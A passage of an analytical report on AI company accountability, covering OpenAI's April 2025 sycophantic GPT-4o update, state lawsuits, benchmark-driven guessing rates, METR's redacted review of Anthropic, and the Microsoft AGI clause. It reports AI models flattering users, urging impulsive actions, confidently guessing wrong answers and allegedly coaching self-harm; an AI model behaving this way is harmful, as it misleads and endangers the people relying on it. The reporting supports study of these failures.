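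The kind of advice each group gave probably mattered as well. Safety researchers often offer a technique, and a model that follows instructions better is also easier to sell. Several of Ali's interviewees, by contrast, recalled a case where the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature. OpenAI also described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem", so the people working on it have skills that its engineers already admire. Ethics teams included social scientists and philosophers, whose skills are harder for engineers to judge.

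Some of the best-known ethics researchers now work outside the large companies. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, and Margaret Mitchell joined Hugging Face. They can criticise Google freely but no longer have access to its models before release.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known case against AGI from the ethics side, in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday* as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. According to the issue's introduction, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power".

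Gebru and Torres argue that people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who fear it will cause extinction belong to the same family of movements, whose ideas they trace to eugenics. They say both groups helped fund and staff the companies now racing to build AGI. They also argue that a machine for every purpose has no specification, so engineers can't test it as they would a bridge. In their view, talk about future machines draws attention and money away from badly paid data workers and people whom current systems misjudge, and helps companies avoid responsibility for these people. They would prefer narrow systems with a stated purpose.

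The history of these ideas can't settle whether AGI is dangerous or worth building. The claim about attention is easier to test, and other critics share it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, review the literature on existential risk and conclude that its speculation hinders the regulation of actual harms. They want less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. A literature review can expose hidden assumptions, but it doesn't measure whether such speculation led regulators to do less.

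A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to give the risk of extinction some attention, but it doesn't determine how much, or who should get less.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a catastrophe. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

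The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study they also raised ratings for immediate harms, by 0.18 points, rather than distracting people from them. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the study's one result in the critics' favour. After a correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such fall. The correction was needed because the team had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it three or four would look significant by chance at a 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

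These experiments are well designed, but their participants could worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. The critics' claim is partly about jobs, grants and researchers' time, which are limited. A funder with $10 million who gives more to one problem has less for the others, and participants' reactions to five headlines reveal little about how funders make that choice. A closer test would ask people who award grants to divide a fixed budget after reading one set of headlines or the other.

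Budgets can also grow. In November 2023, at the height of public alarm about extinction, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, much of it on rights, democracy and workers. Talk of AGI may have helped by making AI in general seem urgent, though nobody knows what the foundations would have given without it.

Researchers seem to rank the two kinds of problem similarly. In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 4.5% named bias as their main worry and 4.0% named alignment and control. So the gap in pay and influence between the two communities is probably due more to the priorities of companies and donors than to the concerns of most researchers.

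Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Most specialities would look somewhat separate by this measure, so a comparison with a pair such as computer vision and language research would be useful. The fields overlap more in subject matter than in collaboration. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the safety literature in 2025 and found much work on practical problems with current systems, such as models that fail when somebody slightly alters an input.

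### Can safety researchers question the goal?

Safety research, like the frontier labs, probably attracts believers in AGI. The safety researchers in Field's survey rated the statement that existing methods can produce AGI 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Most wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". The survey included only ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and judging by the averages, apparently only seven rated the statements. Still, a larger sample would probably not reverse the result.

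Safety researchers probably gain some of AGI's prestige from this shared premise. They pass Ngo's test of taking AGI seriously, which someone who studies biased hiring software may fail. They also seem more important when a lab says its future models will be more powerful, because they promise to control those models. Part of the respect may also be for their technical skill. This is hard to separate from respect for taking AGI seriously, because the same researchers often have the skill and take AGI seriously.

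Sharing the premise can also make a safety plan depend on reaching the goal. The superalignment team first aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would then help to control smarter machines. A machine that can do a scientist's job is close to what many people mean by AGI. A team with this plan can argue about the order and speed of the work, but it can hardly conclude that nobody should build such a machine.

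But some of the strongest opponents of building superintelligence accept the same premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years on technical safety research, now campaigns for an international halt. Hinton and Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, records their disagreements over strategy, including criticism of the safety community for having supported the leading AGI companies.

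Employment seems to restrain people's criticism more than belief in AGI does. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But staff didn't know it would go unused, and several of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly to protect their shares. Hinton left Google in 2023, with his belief in AGI unchanged, so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

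Safety researchers can and do ask whether anyone should build AGI yet, but they less often ask whether it is a coherent goal, or whether a set of narrower systems would serve people better. Even a campaign to ban superintelligence treats it as the most important thing the field could produce, which may add to the fame of the people trying to build it. Ethics researchers such as Gebru reject the claim that superintelligence matters most, but companies have little reason to hire them to argue this.

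## Does the goal weaken accountability to users?

If companies have little reason to hire critics such as Gebru, users have to hold them to account from outside. They can complain, stop paying or sue, but these work better when somebody can show what the product was supposed to do. The pursuit of AGI probably makes that harder to show, because it leads companies to sell one system for almost every use. But most of the failures users have suffered so far also have a simpler commercial explanation.

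### Testing a system with no stated purpose

Engineers test a product under "standard operating conditions", but according to Gebru and Torres, as cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a system meant to act in any environment has none. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they extend this objection to existing products. They call these products "unscoped and thus unsafe" because companies built them on the way to AGI and sell them for any task.

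A little statistics shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a tester tries n conversations, picked at random from those that users will have, and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in a thousand. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 500,000 failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, and nobody can draw such a sample before launch if people may use the product for anything. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024)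 notes that representative tests of general-purpose systems are hard to design and that some faults appear only in real use.

But a company can sample real conversations after launch and learn, over time, the normal conditions of use for even a general system. It can also set standards for individual uses. OpenAI, for example, could promise a certain accuracy on questions about drug doses without promising anything about poetry. Gebru and Torres are therefore too pessimistic when they say that such systems can't be properly tested. It is more defensible to say that much of the testing happens late, so the first users bear more of the risk.

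### Tools with a clear purpose also fail

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that companies, journalists and even critics tend to assume that AI products work. For example, audits of hiring software often check whether it selects different groups at similar rates, but rarely whether it picks good employees. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused harm.

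Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Idaho, people with disabilities suddenly lost much of their Medicaid support and asked how the state had calculated it. Officials called the formula a trade secret. A court ordered its disclosure, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors.

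The team looked for failures, so the 283 cases can't show how often AI products fail. But most of the examples are single-purpose tools whose builders were not trying to create AGI, so a stated purpose evidently doesn't guarantee that a product works.

A product's failure is easier to prove when the product is supposed to do something specific. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool's accuracy seemed high in internal tests. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against their own hospital's records and found that it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The claim that an assistant is helpful is much harder to refute than the claim that a tool predicts sepsis.

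Sellers can dispute the conditions of a test even when the product does only one thing. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues point out that the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and that its advice to raise them was buried in manuals. The seller of a general chatbot can make far more objections of this kind, such as that the user asked the wrong question, chose the wrong model or should have consulted a doctor.

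They dismissed fears of highly capable AI as premature, partly because so many products didn't work at all. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that part of their argument harder to maintain, although a model that can prove a theorem may still misread somebody's benefit claim.

### Harm as somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily agreed that AI can cause harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus link this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each team can work on one without knowing the details of the others.

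The more general participants' work was, the less responsible they felt for how it was used. A researcher who found a new way to optimise models called its possible applications "potentially endless" and could think of no particular misuse that worried him. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. By this reasoning, a company that builds the most general model would feel the least responsible for any particular use of it.

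The interviews also suggest that work on preventing harm has low status. Teams often left it undone or gave it to contractors, unless it fitted into a technical task, as some work on bias and privacy did. One university researcher said that conference audiences don't ask about ethics and "usually they just want to see your result". If talented people choose work that earns esteem, fewer of them will work on reliability and complaints, just as fewer work on data preparation.

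The London survey offers a little more evidence. Only 4% of respondents named poor performance, such as confident errors, as their main worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the harms researchers expected with those the British public expected. Both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while researchers ranked reduced social contact fourth. Researchers may think bad customer service is easier to fix, but the people who have to deal with it seem to care more about it.

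Widder and Nafus mostly studied people outside the largest companies. OpenAI builds and sells ChatGPT itself, so it can't easily blame a distant supplier. The problem is more likely when another business builds on a lab's model. If a bank's chatbot gives bad advice, the bank can blame the model and the lab can blame the bank's instructions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) observes that responsibility can also disappear inside one organisation when several teams share it, so large labs can have the problem too.

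None of this requires a belief in AGI. Programmers have valued modularity since the 1970s, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT. But one case supports Gebru and Torres's preference for products with a definite use. Developers can more easily imagine someone's bad experience when they know what that person will be doing with the product. A team building a body scanner imagined how customers might have a bad experience, scanned one another and described how it felt. They also changed the design after trials with users.

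### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that caused the model to flatter users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

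OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers on several "reward signals", and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are only two signals, quality and popularity, and that popularity has weight w:

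reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × popularity

An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity has a weight of 0.2 and quality 0.8, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two are weighted equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever popularity's weight is above 0.375, so a company that adds a sensible signal but gives it slightly too much weight can teach the model the opposite of what the company wanted.

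OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no launch test for it. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

Gebru and Torres's argument fits part of this story. OpenAI said that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use "wasn't a primary focus". But the trial involved real users with their own questions, so the company had a sample of normal use. It lacked a good measure of success, because it tracked whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not made a test for it.

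The best evidence that AGI played a role is what OpenAI did test. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked potential frontier models for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It used tests for hallucinations (confident false statements) and deception mostly to track progress, and they seldom blocked a launch. A company that expects to build extremely powerful AI would naturally arrange its tests this way. Still, any company would want to avoid helping a terrorist, and flattery is harder to measure.

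The commercial explanation is simpler, since companies were adjusting their products to win users' approval long before chatbots existed. In this case OpenAI gave too much weight to what its users wanted, or at least to what their clicks suggested they wanted.

Users and outside experts did have some influence afterwards. Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, though users cannot enforce that promise. Customers' power over a company doesn't always protect them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users demanded the old model back, often because they missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

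### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it simulate compassion so people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In its suit, Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide or hurt others.

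OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures may well be right, but we can learn little from averages about a small number of teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours in a crisis.

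*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. A court can apply these laws without a stated purpose for ChatGPT by comparing what OpenAI told the public about safety with what the company knew. Raji and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2022, noting that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving intent to deceive.

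This approach worked against Meta in New Mexico, where a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its social media platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The states still have to prove their allegations against OpenAI, which will probably argue, as Meta did, that the law protects its product's output as free speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

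Even OpenAI's opponents in court mostly blame its pursuit of profit. Prosecutors called that pursuit reckless, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). In an earlier suit, the Florida Attorney General accused the company of putting speed to market and commercial gain ahead of safety. But some of the October suits also ask courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. This demand concerns the company's larger ambition and would do little for a teenager who has already had bad advice from ChatGPT.

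### Why some models guess

Users also need to know when a model can't answer a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, the firm had found rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

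These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not all questions. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong about 18% of the time. One that knows only 50% but guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong about 6% of the time, so it misleads people less often despite knowing less.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right gains from guessing if p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

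p > c/(1 + c)

Many benchmarks deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so even a wild guess is worth making. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, the model should guess only when its confidence is above 75%. For a question about a drug dose, a patient might want that threshold to be 99%, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points.

This is perhaps the clearest way the pursuit of prestige could hurt users, since a lab that wants the top score has a reason to train its model to guess. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all aim at AGI and compete on benchmarks, and their rates range from 4% to 59%. A goal they share can't explain such a large difference. Each company seems to have considerable freedom to decide how often its models guess, and a lab can pursue AGI without accepting a high rate.

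### Asking authors to consider the effects

Conferences have tried to make researchers think about the people their work affects. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement, although authors could write that the requirement didn't apply to them. In 2021, it replaced the requirement with a checklist and encouraged authors to discuss negative effects.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of the 2020 statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the conference's 2020 papers and concluded that such rules need better incentives and clearer guidance. David Liu and colleagues read 231 statements from 2021 for *Examining Responsibility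 and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). They looked at how much power authors thought they had to prevent harm and whom they held responsible for preventing it, the same issues that Widder and Nafus raised with developers.

Researchers who develop a general method can truthfully write that its effects depend on how people use it, so the requirement to discuss effects is easiest to meet where it might matter most. The requirement also applies only after the research is finished. Stanford University tried an earlier check by making some grants conditional on an ethics review. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers who responded to their survey thought the review had influenced the design of their project. The respondents may have judged the review generously because their funding depended on it, but researchers can still change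 their plans at that stage.

Conference rules also don't cover much of what reaches users, because frontier labs don't submit product updates to NeurIPS. OpenAI publishes "system cards" about its safety tests for major launches, but it treated the April 2025 update as a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that the release notes lacked detail.

### Ambition or ordinary business?

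Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable. IBM lost a customer for Watson when the cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled their project after spending $62 million without results. Frontier labs employ large product teams, and in 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its applications business. So product work can bring money and rank even in a company that aims at AGI.

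But customers can only punish failures they notice. A programmer may find out within minutes that a model's code doesn't run, whereas someone who enjoys a model's flattery may never complain. And the person harmed is often not the customer. Raji and colleagues describe Davone Jackson, who spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter because a tenant-screening tool wrongly reported an arrest record. The tool's customers were landlords, so Jackson could not punish the company by cancelling a subscription.

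Companies without any ambition to build AGI have harmed users in similar ways. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general sent a letter warning a dozen companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists makers of companion apps such as Chai, Nomi and Replika among the recipients, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Italy's data protection authority had already acted against Replika in 2023, partly because of the risks to children. Meta's settlement with the states, worth up to $18 billion, concerns claims that it made Facebook and Instagram addictive to children, which it could have done without any interest in superintelligence.

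Commercial pressure alone can explain flattery, hasty launches and misleading claims about safety. The goal of AGI is more helpful in explaining why labs offer a general-purpose assistant before anyone has set standards for its main uses, and why OpenAI's launch tests covered biological weapons before they covered flattery. Even here the goal's influence is uncertain, because a single product for everybody is also good business.

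A fair comparison would use equally general assistants from companies that aim at AGI and companies that don't. Researchers could report the same faults to each company and record how long it took to fix them. They could also ask which tests can stop a launch. If the companies that aim at AGI did worse, the goal would probably be partly to blame.

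## Does the goal weaken accountability to regulators?

Regulators can set conditions in advance, while users can usually act only after a product has failed them. To set those conditions, regulators need legal authority and reliable information. The pursuit of AGI gives governments a reason to hold back from regulating and companies a reason to keep secrets. But it also makes a few researchers so valuable that they can push their employers to accept rules.

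### AGI as a reason to wait

In 2025 the AI Now Institute argued that the race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect the public. Rules for today's products look like wasted effort if AGI will soon transform everything, and they also look dangerous if a rival would build it anyway. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to solve climate change together. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so we should build more data centres. Earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how their product would help, while promoters of AGI do not.

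The institute also thinks that talk of AGI leads officials to consult the wrong people, because it makes engineers look like experts on medicine, schools and employment. Officials may then overlook nurses, who know a lot about what could go wrong when a hospital introduces AI.

People do argue for waiting to regulate AI, but it is harder to show that this argument persuades lawmakers. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters mostly said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in their competition with China, an argument they could have made without the goal of AGI. The institute itself describes a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on an ambitious computing programme,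 partly out of fear of Japan.

The promise of AGI can also justify strict rules. A government that expects machines more capable than any person has more reason to control who builds them than one that expects slightly better chatbots. The institute recognises that fear of powerful AI has contributed to American limits on exports to China. These limits are a serious form of regulation, but they do nothing for Americans who are denied a home or a benefit because of a faulty system. The promise of AGI may therefore affect what governments regulate more than how much they regulate.

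### What outsiders can find out

Without an agreed definition of AGI, officials will struggle to judge how close it is or what evidence would show that it is near. Salvaggio describes an interview in which Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein drifted between several definitions. Much of the evidence is also inside the companies.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine some of this evidence to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could be an early form of recursive self-improvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took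 no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

METR's main measure was a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If we simply divide up the increase, progress without that help would have been

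1 + (1 − 0.8) × (2 − 1) = 1.2

times the earlier rate.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

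The difference between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public is more troubling. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. If that figure was right, the public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more, as METR suggested. However, Anthropic also said in the private report that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

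METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

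Every company keeps secrets, but the pursuit of AGI makes secrecy about research methods more valuable, since a lab that expects AI to build better AI could lose its lead by revealing its methods. In banking, examiners read records that the public never sees, and they can restrict a bank's business if they find a problem. METR also read private records, but it could only publish its conclusions, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence it could publish with them. If a regulator had METR's access and a bank examiner's powers, the redactions would matter much less.

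### When AGI was a term in a contract

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI also affected who could use and profit from OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them, but would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

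The broad definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for this purpose, which may be why the companies privately agreed on the profit test of about $100 billion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly feared it would do so too early. OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had one to deny it, so neither was a suitable judge. A regulator that relied on a company's own declaration would face the same problem.

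OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, but its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The panel was better than relying on OpenAI's word, but it would have settled a private dispute, and no public authority had a role in it.

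In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the terms in their agreement that still depended on AGI. OpenAI (2026) says that Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the article may describe the April change, since Microsoft had already given up exclusivity then.

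Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, but this apparently had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, an official announcement that AGI had arrived could have started a review with billions of dollars at stake. The two companies, which are among the best-advised in the world, had tried to make a contract depend on AGI, then replaced that condition with dates and a cap on payments. Legislators who want to write AGI into a law will probably have similar trouble.

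### Researchers who change company policy

Because top researchers are scarce, some have influence over their employers' politics. Curi reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best people.

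Other explanations are possible. OpenAI says its positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to public anger and safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable. Researchers may exaggerate their influence, and executives may understate it. The cancelled donation is perhaps the best evidence of the researchers' influence, because they had objected to that particular group.

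Nobody elected these researchers. They formally answer to managers who can't easily replace them, so the opinions of colleagues and rival employers may matter more. Many also own shares in the companies they want governments to regulate. When they persuade an employer to support a state bill, elected legislators still make the decision. That check is missing when they obstruct an agreement with a government. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. They may have been right to do so, but voters had no way to hold them responsible.

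Officials in Washington complain that AI companies have become inconsistent, opposing a proposal at one point and supporting it at another. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had recently signed with the president. The complaint still has some force, because an official who negotiates with a chief executive needs to know whether the company will keep to the agreement if its scientists object. But some inconsistency is a good sign, since a company that used to oppose regulation has to change its position to become more accountable.

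Researchers have this influence because they are scarce, and it may not last. If METR is right that AI is already responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, the pursuit of AGI may eventually leave companies needing fewer human researchers.

### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter, shows how closely researchers and executives can agree. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 people had signed the letter when it appeared on 28 July, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

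*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing such tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

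If each lab would slow down only when the others did, a government can help by applying the same rule to all of them. The letter makes this politically easier, since officials can quote the people building the systems. But it doesn't specify who should decide when to slow down, or what evidence would be enough. Much of that evidence would have to come from the signatories' own employers, as METR's did.

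### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by Thursday 1 October 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals that day, and OpenAI confirmed them in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October, OpenAI defended its decision on X. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) sets out the sequence, and the researchers wrote in a letter of 8 October that OpenAI had fired them the week before.

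OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the alleged breach involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

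Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their version in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and he wrote on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad intentions. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.

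Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about less readable models. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The two accounts differ most clearly on whether there were settled rules to break. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI could help resolve this by publishing the rules that applied at the time. Proof of good motives wouldn't settle the dispute, because a company can have a good reason to punish careless handling of secrets even when the employee's motive is safety.

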